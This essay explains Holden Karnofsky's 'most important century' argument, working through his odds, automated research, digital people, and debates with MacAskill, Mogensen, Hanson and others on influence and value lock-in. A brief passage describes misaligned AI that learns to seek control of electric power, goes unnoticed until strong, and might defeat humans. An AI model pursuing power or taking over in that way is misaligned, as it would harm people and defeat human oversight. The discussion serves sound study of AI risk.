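# What Holden Karnofsky means by "the most important century"

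## The claim, the chain of events behind it and the odds Karnofsky gave

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity because of artificial intelligence. If AI systems became able to do scientific research, technology might advance so fast that humans would lose their central place in the world within decades, and whatever took that place could fill the galaxy for billions of years. Karnofsky admits in his summary of the argument, *The "most important century" blog post series*, that the thesis has a "wacky, sci-fi feel" and is far from where he expected to end up. He had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for global health and development charities backed by good evidence, before he moved into riskier philanthropy at Open Philanthropy.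 He said in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, that he could point to many reports on parts of the argument but to no single place that set out the whole, and he meant the series to be that place.

*"Most important century" series: roadmap* (2021), the opening outline, claims that technologies developed this century will end the role of humans as the main force in world events, and that whatever succeeds humans will create very stable civilisations across the galaxy. Karnofsky defines "most important" in more detail in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, an appendix to the collected edition, *The Most Important Century*, though he warns that this detail is "not likely to be of interest to most readers". He separates two meanings. In the first, this century is the most important for humanity, because humans as we know them stop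 being the main force in events and this is their best opportunity to influence what follows. In the second, it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because lasting values become fixed during the century. He considers the second higher-stakes but less likely, and gives rough odds for each.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar claim at least three times before Karnofsky did, and MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, collects the passages. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he called the present "the hinge of history" and added that our descendants could spread through the galaxy. He went further in a talk at the Oxford Union in June 2015. He thought it fairly likely that the observable universe holds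 no other intelligent beings, in which case humans alone could give rise to a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years, or could end the chance of one. Parfit was therefore already describing stakes on the scale of Karnofsky's second meaning.

Karnofsky's argument differs from Parfit's. As MacAskill points out, Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it, and the one argument in the talk concerns extinction. A disaster such as a large asteroid could kill everyone while we all live on one planet, so the danger should fall once people have settled others. That reasoning picks out a period of centuries, whereas Karnofsky can narrow the period to a single century only because he has a particular mechanism in mind.

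### From automated research to a galaxy-wide civilisation

The chain of events starts with transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had already defined this roughly as AI that brings on a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The series defines it more loosely, as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". People could disagree about whether such a future had arrived, so the forecasts in the series rely on something more specific.

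In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky introduces PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, as AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It need not be one system. Karnofsky imagines some AIs that write papers, others that design experiments or manufacturing processes, others that judge originality or check for errors, and "manager" AIs that allocate the work. Rather than a single deliberate project, he expects companies to build different systems for different purposes until together they cover all the research work that once required a person. He prefers the term to "artificial general intelligence" because PASTA does not have to match humans at every task outside research.

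Why would automated research matter so much more than other automation? Karnofsky's answer is a feedback loop that, in his view, drove most of economic history. More resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas produced more resources. The summary page illustrates the loop with a toy economy that starts with eight units of food and eight ideas. Each idea multiplies the food supply by 1.5, so the result is

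8 × 1.5⁸ ≈ 205 units,

enough for 205 people, who have 205 ideas. A second round on the same rule would multiply the food by 1.5²⁰⁵, a number of 37 digits, so the toy cannot describe any real economy for long. It does show why growth of this sort outruns ordinary exponential growth: the rate itself goes up as the population does.

The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, during the demographic transition, when population growth levelled off and extra resources made people richer without making more of them. Ideas kept coming at about the same pace. PASTA would restore the loop by using AIs in place of extra people, since more resources could buy more AIs, which would have more ideas. The systems could copy themselves, run at different speeds, and look for cheaper ways to make further systems. In Karnofsky's account, they would not have to be cleverer than people, as long as they matched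 humans at making more PASTA. A runaway process in which AI redesigns its own mind is possible but not required. Ordinary computers have had no such effect because innovation still depends on human researchers.

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries; at 3% it doubles in about 23 years. In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, Karnofsky suggests that PASTA could raise growth to 100% a year or more, which would double the economy at least once a year. He cites two Open Philanthropy reports on "explosive" growth. One defines it as at least 30% a year, enough to double the economy in under three years, and concludes that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible. The other extrapolates the economy's long-run acceleration and projects explosive growth at some time between 2043 and 2065, although its author warns that the model does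 not fit the industrial revolution well and that readers should take the projection loosely. Karnofsky also notes an open debate over whether growth has accelerated steadily or has only differed between a few periods.

So the explosion is consistent with history, but history gives little reason to expect it on a particular date. The argument for it depends mostly on the word "all" in the definition of PASTA. If people still had to do some essential part of research, their limited number would hold back the rest, as it does now. Karnofsky concedes in the collected edition that he could have said more about how complete the automation has to be, and one of the appendices describes this as a weak point of the series.

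One possible outcome of the explosion is digital people, which *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes as computer simulations of people, perhaps made by copying human brains into software. Karnofsky assumes that they would be conscious and deserve human rights. Unlike us, they could be copied, run faster, or reset to an earlier state. They could soon become so numerous and fast that biological humans would play only a small part in events.

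The other branch is misaligned AI, which pursues its own objectives in conflict with what humans want. Karnofsky worries about this because developers train such systems by trial and error, without much understanding of what goes on inside. He imagines a system that receives a positive signal whenever its actions bring more electric power under its control. It ends up seeking electric power for its own sake, and nobody notices the difference until the system is strong. A collection of such systems might defeat humans outright, or fight each other with people caught in the conflict. Karnofsky also allows for "something else". He does not claim to know which branch is more likely, or that the result would be good.

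The last step in the chain is expansion across the galaxy. Digital people could live anywhere a computer can run, which would make other planets much easier to settle, and misaligned AI wouldn't need a breathable atmosphere either. Karnofsky estimates that the expansion would take about 1.4 billion years at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, though he thinks this is probably a large overestimate. Even at the speed of light, it would take tens of thousands of years. The second meaning therefore requires that events before 2100 determine what kind of galaxy-wide civilisation there will be, not that it exist by then. This could happen, for instance, because software can return a digital society to an earlier state whenever its rulers or beliefs start to change.

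### The sum

Karnofsky put numbers on the chain in the burden-of-proof post, which he published on 17 August 2021. He gave PASTA, or something close enough to count as transformative AI, more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. The supplement takes over from there. If something like PASTA arrives this century, the first meaning has "at least a 50/50 chance" of being true and the second at least 25%. Multiplying through gives

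first meaning: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3  
second meaning: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6

or about 33% and 17%.

These products explain the 15-30% that Karnofsky gives for his overall claim in the August post. A footnote ties the figure to the two separate steps, so the 30% should belong to the first meaning and the 15% to the second, both rounded down a little. Because he doesn't separate the two meanings when he gives the figure, it can be misread as a range of uncertainty around a single estimate. Since he says "at least" for each conditional step, the products are closer to minimums than to best guesses.

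The multiplication also doesn't account for when PASTA arrives, though this doesn't matter much. PASTA in 2098 would leave hardly any time for the rest of the chain to happen before the century ended, but three quarters of the probability that Karnofsky gives to PASTA this century (50% out of 67%) falls before 2060, leaving at least forty years.

The first factor matters more. Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy report that forecast artificial general intelligence almost entirely from how long people had been trying to build it and how much effort they had put in. Its best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Using 20% instead of two thirds lowers the odds for the two meanings to 10% and 5%. Those odds are still high for a claim about the whole future of the galaxy, but Karnofsky's own figures also depend on his more detailed evidence about AI.

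The two posts also attach the same number to different events in the last step. In the August post, the final 50% is the chance that whatever has become the main force in the world "will be able to create" a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying this by the 50% for the step before gives the supplement's 25%. But in the supplement, 25% is the chance that enough value lock-in happens this century. The main force might be able to create a stable civilisation but never do so, or do so only after 2100. The roadmap falls between the two posts, since it says that the new main force will create stable civilisations but gives no date.

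If the chance of having the ability were exactly 50%, the supplement's figure would hold only if every civilisation that could lock in its values did so by the end of the century. But the estimate is "at least" 50%, so the chance could be higher. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of having the ability is 80% and that 60% of civilisations with the ability lock in their values by 2100. The chance of lock-in by 2100 is then 48%, close enough to the half that Karnofsky needs. He says he does not mean to be precise, so it would be unfair to treat the discrepancy as a failed calculation. But a reader convinced by the argument for the ability may still doubt the second meaning, because a civilisation able to lock in its values might not do so this century.

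### Automated research in late 2026

Since Karnofsky gave his odds in 2021, companies have begun to measure how much research AI can do. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, found uneven results. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and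 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These results cover one field of research, in which people still set the priorities and judge the results, so they fall well short of PASTA. OpenAI also expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, the same weak point Karnofsky conceded in 2021.

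Karnofsky has since joined the AI company Anthropic, where his wife is president and a co-founder. In July 2025 he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, that AI could not yet match a good human team at research and development, even with a lot of help. He described a grey area between AIs that cannot keep up with humans at all and AIs that can keep up mind for mind, and OpenAI's figures from a year later look very much like that grey area. He also put the chance that things go well at roughly 50/50, which is a judgement about the outcome and does not update any of his odds from 2021. A more recent dated forecast comes from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which puts the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, almost double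 the author's earlier estimate. AI research is only one part of what PASTA would have to cover, though Karnofsky regards it as the most likely early sign of the rest.

Forecasts like this one affect only the first factor in the calculation, the probability of PASTA this century. Someone who now thinks PASTA almost certain this century, and who keeps Karnofsky's other numbers, gets about 1/2 for the first meaning and 1/4 for the second. Faster progress in AI cannot raise these figures further, because the remaining uncertainty is about what happens to humans and their values once PASTA exists.

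## The first meaning: humans' last chance to shape what comes after them

In Karnofsky's first meaning, a transition this century takes humans out of their central role, and people alive before it have the best chance humans will ever get to influence the large future that follows. In the supplement, Karnofsky connects this chance to the transition with the words "due to", but the transition doesn't guarantee the chance. If nobody could steer the transition, humans would lose their central role without having had a chance to shape what came next, and the century would be momentous for them but not the most important in Karnofsky's sense.

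### The outcomes that count

Several outcomes would qualify. Civilisation could end entirely. Humans as we know them could die out or become a very small part of the population, for instance in a world of digital people. AI systems could spread across the galaxy pursuing their own objectives, with humans fairly irrelevant by comparison.

Humans can be outnumbered and still be the main force in world events, since chickens already outnumber them several times over. Digital people would matter because they would do the work and make the decisions that humans now make, and do both faster. For the same reason, PASTA by itself isn't enough to displace humans as the main force. AI systems could take over all research while people still decided what the research was for, and the economy might then grow explosively with humans still in charge. Karnofsky doesn't discuss this case in the supplement,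 but it is a reason not to treat the first meaning as certain once PASTA exists.

Humans could also lose control without any takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how decision-makers in business, government and culture might all come under pressure to rely less on people as AI improves. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use their growing economic power to influence policy and public opinion, and so become more powerful still. States could use AI to influence what people believe and do, making it harder for them to organise against the change. This would be the event Karnofsky describes, but the opportunity would be hard to date because humans would not lose control on any particular day. People would probably be most able to resist in the early years, when they had little reason to think anything was wrong.

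The starting point matters most clearly in the case of digital people. Karnofsky expects the first ones to copy themselves and work far faster than ordinary humans could follow, so who they are and what virtual conditions they live in could have lasting effects. Suppose there are a thousand digital people and their number doubles every month. After 23 months there would be more than eight billion. If they all copied themselves at the same rate and the copies kept their originals' views, a group with 600 of the first thousand members would still make up 60% of the population. Copies might change their minds, and some people might copy themselves more eagerly than others. The most eager would then soon dominate, which is another reason the choice of the first digital people matters.

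Karnofsky worries that misaligned AI could permanently rule out any successor that is even like humans. With this risk, people's main task this century would be to prevent that outcome while they still can, whereas with digital people they would also be choosing among many kinds of human-like future.

The end of civilisation fits the definition less neatly. Humans would stop being the main force in events, but if nothing came after them, there would be no large future to influence. The case still qualifies because people could have prevented the collapse, and so could have decided whether there would be a large future at all. An opportunity can count even if nobody takes it, as MacAskill also allows in his own account of what makes a time important. On that account, someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have discouraged him from entering politics, but chose not to, would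 count as highly influential despite having changed nothing.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds a related problem in MacAskill's wording, which assumes that humanity survives long enough to settle the stars. He suggests requiring only that the *expected* number of future people be vast. The same change would help Karnofsky, since a century can end in extinction and still have begun with a good chance of a very large future. The revised claim would still exclude a century that ends in a collapse nobody could have prevented.

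### Most important for whom?

Karnofsky is claiming that this century is the most important for humans in particular. The most important century for chimpanzees may have been in the past, perhaps when humans were starting to emerge. Whatever comes after humans may have its most important century in the future, although he adds that it might be this one. A digital person living in the year 5000 could therefore truthfully say that their own century mattered most to their kind without contradicting him.

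The chimpanzee example matches only half of Karnofsky's definition. The arrival of humans determined much of what happened to chimpanzees, but no chimpanzee could have done anything about it. In his summary of the series, Karnofsky explains that he means both that significant events will occur this century and that the people living in it have the chance to affect huge numbers of people to come.

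Making the claim relative to humans also rules out most later centuries as rivals to this one, so the serious rivals are earlier centuries. Once humans have lost their central role, they will have little power to influence what happens, so they are unlikely to get a better chance later.

### The objection from earlier centuries

How could people now have more influence than those who came before them, when every earlier century helped to produce this one? Mogensen makes the general point by quoting Orwell, "Who controls the past controls the future." For example, anyone who had managed to halt the scientific revolution would have affected the arrival of AI more than almost anyone can today.

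Karnofsky responds in a footnote, where he accepts that past actions have had ripple effects on the coming transition but calls those effects highly chaotic and unpredictable compared with the effects of actions taken closer to it. Nobody could have aimed the earlier effects, even if they were enormous. His response therefore works only if a century's importance depends on what people can deliberately bring about, rather than on how much they cause.

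MacAskill's concept of influentialness makes this distinction more exact. He defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. His original post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), compares two altruists who care most about the long-run future, one living now and one living at another time. If you would rather give an extra unit of resources to the one living now, and it has to be spent on direct work, then now is the more influential time. He proposed a megajoule of stored energy as a working unit, which could be grain in the past, oil today or antimatter in the future.

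On this definition, how influential a time is depends heavily on what people know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape the whole future of the human race but can't know it. The hunter-gatherer lives at a "pivotal" time but not an influential one, because he can't use his resources to do much expected good. This supports Karnofsky's footnote. Early humans may have had more effect on the pace of technology than anyone alive now, but they couldn't have known that their inventions would one day lead to AI, let alone influenced what kind.

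Other cases are harder for Karnofsky to explain. MacAskill's 2019 list of candidate times includes the formation of the major world religions and the drafting of the American constitution. Both had effects that lasted for centuries, and some of the people involved intended them to. John Adams wrote that American institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, so it was vital that they "should begin right". MacAskill accepts that some of the founders may be exceptions to his view that people in the past understood too little to use their opportunities. "Highly chaotic" is therefore too sweeping a description of the past. The footnote is more convincing about the transition itself, since Adams could plan for a lasting republic but not for digital people.

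A passage from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, which MacAskill quotes in the same post, contains another possible answer. Lewis pointed out that each generation has power over its successors but also limits the power of its predecessors by rebelling against what they left behind. He imagined one "dominant age" that does both more successfully than any other. If this century were such an age, people could undo much of what earlier centuries had handed down, however carefully it was planned. Lewis added that only a small minority within the dominant age would hold this power. MacAskill similarly says that influence belongs to particular people at particular times, since a farmer in the Central African Republic cannot use the opportunities that might make the present influential. Very few people may therefore be able to use the best opportunity that humans will have.

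The same standard applies to people now. Karnofsky says we can have a huge impact "if we can make sense of the situation enough to find helpful actions", and he calls this a big "if" because it is hard to say whether many actions would make things better or worse. If we can't make sense of the situation, we are in the hunter-gatherer's position, and the century is pivotal but not influential.

### Will later people be better placed?

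MacAskill suspects that the most influential people are still to come. He argues partly from prior probability, since any given person is unlikely to live at the most influential time, and partly from history. People have become able to do more good with the same resources, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have improved. Both should keep improving, so the people we could pass our resources to should be able to do more with them than we can.

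His main comparison is with a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that mice formed in piles of straw. This person also saw slavery as natural and could have done nothing about an asteroid or a supervolcano. Someone in 1970 was in a much better position, but scientists had not yet developed the idea of nuclear winter. Population ethics, which asks how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people, became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* was published in 1984.

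The argument is meant to guide decisions about money. At a real return of 5% a year, savings grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and the heirs may also spend them more wisely. Suppose a donor has a 60% chance of choosing the right use for some resources and a successor has an 80% chance. If the right choice does one unit of good and the wrong choice does none, the donor should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to pass the resources on. MacAskill doesn't conclude that people should save for ever, because the growth of knowledge will slow down and each generation that waits has less of the future left to affect.

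Mogensen doubts the trend. MacAskill compares the present with several past dates, but he says little about whether people in 1600 were better placed than people in earlier times. MacAskill's evidence mostly shows that we are unusually influential compared with everyone before us. This weakens the extrapolation but helps Karnofsky, who needs that comparison to answer the objection from earlier centuries.

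Mogensen also asks whose beliefs we should use to calculate expected good. MacAskill says we should use our own. But we know a lot about which actions in 1600 would have turned out well, so judged by our beliefs, people at the time *could* have done enormous good. Their ignorance and moral mistakes made them unlikely to choose those actions, but not unable to do them. Mogensen describes a possible solution, which is to consider what would have happened if people in the past had tried to do as much good as they could. We use their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen, and ours to judge how much good it would have done. This keeps MacAskill's verdict on the hunter-gatherer, who would have had no idea what to choose.

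The distinction between spending and investing is harder to defend. MacAskill counts time spent on increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment. Yet he also mentions shaping values through religious institutions as a possible example of direct influence in 1600, and it is unclear why one counts as investing and the other as spending. The natural solution, defining investment as any use of resources for the sake of the distant future, would leave no choice between the two, because anyone who thinks the distant future matters most should then always invest.

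Even a clear distinction would not complete the argument, because investing may have become more valuable too. Mogensen imagines a case in which spending and investing have always done equal good, and both have done more good over time. The evidence would then suggest that they are equally good today, and the fact that spending now achieves more than it used to would be no reason to invest instead. MacAskill doesn't compare the two at each date, which he would have to do to advise a donor.

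His extrapolation also requires someone suitable to inherit our resources, and this requirement matters more for Karnofsky. The argument still holds if digital people succeed us and share our values, because they could inherit those resources and would probably know far more than we do. But if misaligned AI takes control, there is nobody suitable to inherit them.

MacAskill allows for this in a footnote, where he treats the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in as a reason to discount the future and keeps it separate from influentialness. But the risk alone does little to weaken the case for saving. If there is a one-in-three chance that humans lose control this century, and all savings then become worthless, the expected return over 200 years falls from about 17,000-fold to about 11,500-fold, which is still a strong case for saving. The better reason to spend sooner is that resources might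 improve the transition, but only if people use them beforehand. The strength of this reason depends on whether anyone knows how to improve the transition.

So the inductive argument still applies before the transition, but over a much shorter period. A donor in the 2020s might reasonably pass resources to someone in the 2030s who understands AI better, but not to someone living after a takeover. Karnofsky similarly recommends taking whatever "robustly good actions" are available now and otherwise getting into a better position to act later. Because nobody knows when the transition will happen, anyone who waits to learn more also risks acting too late.

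People may not be at their wisest just before the transition. MacAskill warns in his essay that rapid change makes long-term plans less reliable. He developed the point in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He asked listeners to imagine the past hundred years of technological progress happening in ten, while people thought and governed at their usual speed. The Manhattan Project would have led to the bombing of Hiroshima in three months, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real thirteen-day crisis, believed the Americans would probably have acted more aggressively if they had had only 24 hours.

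This is a problem for both Karnofsky's footnote and MacAskill's extrapolation. Both writers expect people nearer to the transition to better understand what their actions will do, but an explosion in research could make events less predictable just as they became most important. In that case, humans' best opportunity might come some years before the fastest change, while they still had time to think.

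## The second meaning: values fixed across the galaxy for billions of years

Karnofsky's second meaning covers the case in which whatever succeeds humans fills the galaxy with civilisations whose values stay "locked in" for billions of years. Later events could otherwise undo whatever people achieve before the transition. *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, the first post in the series, puts the period at tens of billions of years or more. In the supplement on Cold Takes, Karnofsky adds that "enough" of the locking in must happen this century, but he doesn't say how much is enough.

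In the supplement, Karnofsky imagines the first bacteria claiming to live in the most important five billion years, someone in the scientific revolution in the most important millennium, a digital person in 2080 in the most important decade, and that person's more advanced successors in the most important day. He adds, correctly, that they could all be right, since each period can sit inside the one before. But the examples fit awkwardly with locked-in values, because they describe minds that keep turning into something stranger. Both ideas can hold only if the change stops before 2100 or leaves the locked-in values intact.

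### What has kept societies changing

Karnofsky first described lock-in with an example in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*: an authoritarian government could reprogram its citizens' virtual environment to block or undo any threat to its power. Outsiders could still hack or destroy the server running that environment, but after a long period of space settlement, it might be light-years from anyone who wanted to.

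He later called this discussion "pretty hand-wavy", and he returned to it in November 2021 in *Weak point in "most important century"*. There he defines lock-in as key things about a society, such as who is in power or which ideologies dominate, staying fixed indefinitely. He finds the prospect scary by default, though he says permanent protection of human rights could be good. Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever. Karnofsky lists five reasons they failed, and he thinks technology could remove all five.

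One reason regimes change a lot over time is that rulers age and die, and power passes to their heirs or allies. Digital people would not have to age or die. The historical evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and immortality would do little for them without protection from coups and invasions.

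Populations also change as each generation replaces the last, but a society without death that had filled all its available space might have hardly any turnover. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, MacAskill goes further and expects that people will be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems, and perhaps the children, that come after them. A dictator who designed all citizens to sincerely support the regime would not need to watch them.

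Karnofsky calls the third source of change "chaos," meaning that even a government with full legal authority cannot monitor everything, though whoever controlled the server of a virtual world could. Finnveden and colleagues consider a less exotic method, in which one human-level AI watches each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would fall to about $2,400 a year after two decades.

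Natural events such as droughts and shortages also disrupt societies. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently collapsing civilisation. To have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, a civilisation would need to reduce that risk to about 1 in 100 million per century, ten thousand times lower. They argue that an AI civilisation would be much harder to destroy than ours, because it could not catch diseases, could run on nuclear power if dust blocked out the sun, and could leave the Earth before the sun made it uninhabitable.

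The last item on Karnofsky's list is the search for improvement. Most governments today don't want to freeze their societies, because they are trying to make people's lives better. He expects improvement to slow down eventually, and then some government might prefer to keep things as they are. This step is less secure than the others, because seeing nothing left to improve gives a government little reason to make changes but doesn't give it a reason to stop its successors from making them.

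### Copies, repairs and drift

Small accidents could still add up over billions of years. Karnofsky's answer is digital error correction, for which he relies on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, one of the three authors of *AGI and Lock-in*. Suppose a society stores a single yes-or-no rule, such as whether to hold elections, in three places, and that each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year. Once a year a program compares the copies and overwrites any odd one out with the majority's answer. The wrong answer wins only if at least two copies fail in the same year, which has a probability of

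3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. With fifteen, the rule has less than a 0.1% chance of failing at any time in a billion years. The repairs are essential. Without them, each copy would be more likely corrupt than sound after about 70 years, and a majority vote would be useless. The same method works for computation, if several machines carry out each step and pass on the most common result.

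This arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a data centre damages everything inside it, so the copies have to be far apart. Distance doesn't help if an idea changes the copies' values. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, error correction ensures only that computers store data and run programs correctly. An AI might still change its values because it has correctly processed a new fact or argument. If all fifteen copies find the same argument persuasive, the vote won't reverse the change.

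Finnveden and colleagues' main remedy for drift is to keep an untouched copy of the original mind and wake it to judge difficult cases. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. The revived judge would still have to be briefed on how the world had changed, and the briefing might alter its verdict, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies differently and comparing their answers. An institution that feared drift above all could also forbid troublesome philosophical questions or stop technological progress altogether, but it could do so safely only if it had no rivals.

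### From possible to likely

Karnofsky accepts that a government able to lock in its society might choose not to. But he argues that a society open to change could decide to lock itself in at any time, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it permanent. Open societies should therefore become rare over a long enough period. If an open society had a 0.1% chance of locking in each year, the chance that it had done so would be about 8% after 80 years, 63% after 1,000 and over 99.99% after 10,000.

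These figures support the claim that lock-in will happen eventually, but not that it will happen by 2100. Karnofsky responds that digital people could live through a lot of time before the century ends. If they ran a thousand times faster than humans for its last 20 years, they would experience 20,000 years. This would strengthen the case for lock-in by 2100 if the risk depended on how many political decisions they made, but would strengthen it much less if lock-in depended on building physical defences or travelling between stars.

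The argument also assumes that the chance of lock-in doesn't keep shrinking. If it were 10% in the first century and halved in every century after that, the total chance would never exceed 19%. Finnveden and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a society where lock-in has become permanently unlikely must already have stabilised something. The argument assumes, too, that a locked-in society never becomes open to change again. If the chance of that were 1 in 10,000 each year, lock-in would last 10,000 years on average, which is far longer than any government has lasted but only a hundred-thousandth of a billion years.

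MacAskill thinks that leaders could gradually make their power permanent. They might secure ten years in power, use those years to secure another 20, then another 40, achieving what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Starting from ten years, it takes 27 doublings to reach a term of over a billion years. If each doubling had a 95% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed only about a quarter of the time, so the process is reliable only if the leaders' hold on power strengthens over time. The dates also pose a problem for the second meaning, because leaders who started in 2040 would still be in their third term in 2100.

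MacAskill replies that the point of no return might come long before anyone has the means of permanent control, and might even be in the past. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI-enforced institutions then preserve its liberal ideas, the framers of its constitution will have steered the long-term future in a direction they would have liked. Some of the importance Karnofsky gives to this century would then belong to the 18th century.

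As evidence that rulers would want to lock in their values, MacAskill cites a long record of purges. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. MacAskill also expects rulers to build surveillance and other safeguards simply to survive an explosion of new technology, and longer lives would give them more to gain from staying in power. Lock-in might also happen without a ruler who wants it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how a population's norms change when people use AI frequently, and warns of value lock-in when the method of aligning AI with human values doesn't adapt as those values change.

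### Competition between societies

A government that tightly controls its own people can still be attacked by another government. Karnofsky treats this as a separate source of change, because he sees no particular reason why technology would remove it. The point had been raised against his original account on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. As Karnofsky describes it, the critique was that competition would keep societies changing, and that populations would grow until nearly everyone had to work almost constantly just to survive.

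Hanson later made related objections in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), arguing that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a great deal, and software "consistently rots" although it never dies. Majority repair wouldn't prevent this, since a perfectly preserved program can still fail when everything around it has changed.

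The second meaning requires values that are both fixed and spread across the galaxy. In another post, *Will Design Escape Selection?*, Hanson says he thinks a world government strong enough to control competition would probably prevent interstellar settlement, because distant colonies would threaten that control. A reader replying to *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's post introducing his 2025 essay, similarly objects that settlements too far apart for regular contact would change in different directions. Finnveden and colleagues disagree, arguing that each expedition could carry the same error-corrected values and that colonies that met later could settle their differences by a procedure fixed in advance. That would require AI systems whose values stay the same without supervision from home. A government that didn't trust its systems that far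 would have good reason to prevent settlement, as Hanson expects.

Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might end. The first is that whoever developed PASTA a few months before anyone else might soon be several centuries ahead in technology and take control of the Earth. There is no sign of anyone beyond the Earth who could attack them. For a three-month lead to equal 300 years of progress at the usual rate, research would have to go 1,200 times faster. If a century of progress took a decade, the pace MacAskill has asked people to imagine, the same lead would equal two and a half years. Hanson is sceptical that one AI could suddenly outgrow everyone else.

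Alternatively, the major powers might foresee this danger and agree to divide up the galaxy. Promises between rivals are normally hard to enforce, but MacAskill suggests that both sides could build their military AI to obey the treaty, if each could verify what the other had built. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), advanced AI might also let a country bind itself without a treaty, for instance to retaliate against the use of weapons of mass destruction even if doing so caused it great harm.

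Karnofsky's remaining reason is that space settlements may be easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill concedes that defensive advantages have always been temporary on Earth, where new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches. He thinks star systems might be different, especially once there are no major technologies left to invent. The first settlers could then keep whatever they claimed, and they could claim it quickly. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

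*AGI and Lock-in* mostly sets competition aside. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it, and ask whether it could last. They also assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. With enough loyal AI systems, the institution wouldn't need human soldiers or officials, so nobody could bring it down by withdrawing support. A dominant institution could also make those systems loyal more easily than a company racing its competitors could, because it could ban rival systems and take as long as it liked to examine its own. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue a wide variety of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

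"AGI and Lock-in" argues that fixing values for very long periods is feasible, but says little about how likely anyone is to do it. It considers the arguments about storing information and resisting disruption solid, but is less sure about keeping AI loyal, since it cannot rule out every source of drift. It is most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because such a civilisation could stagnate completely. The second meaning requires a civilisation that lasts a thousand times longer and spreads across the galaxy. The paper puts the probability that a society could remain stable for a trillion years above 50%, though it regards only a figure of at least 20% as robust. Both figures leave out aliens, which are a large exception because Hanson expects competition from them in roughly a billion years.

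### What would count against the second meaning?

Karnofsky divides the long-run possibilities into three. In "full discretionary lock-in", governments fix whatever features of society they choose. In "predictable competitive dynamics", rivalry continues, but its result is foreseeable. The most productive and aggressive digital beings fill the galaxy and perhaps do little except compete for resources. He notes that the Overcoming Bias critique itself predicts something like this. In "true dynamism", the future remains open, perhaps because people have deliberately prevented the other two.

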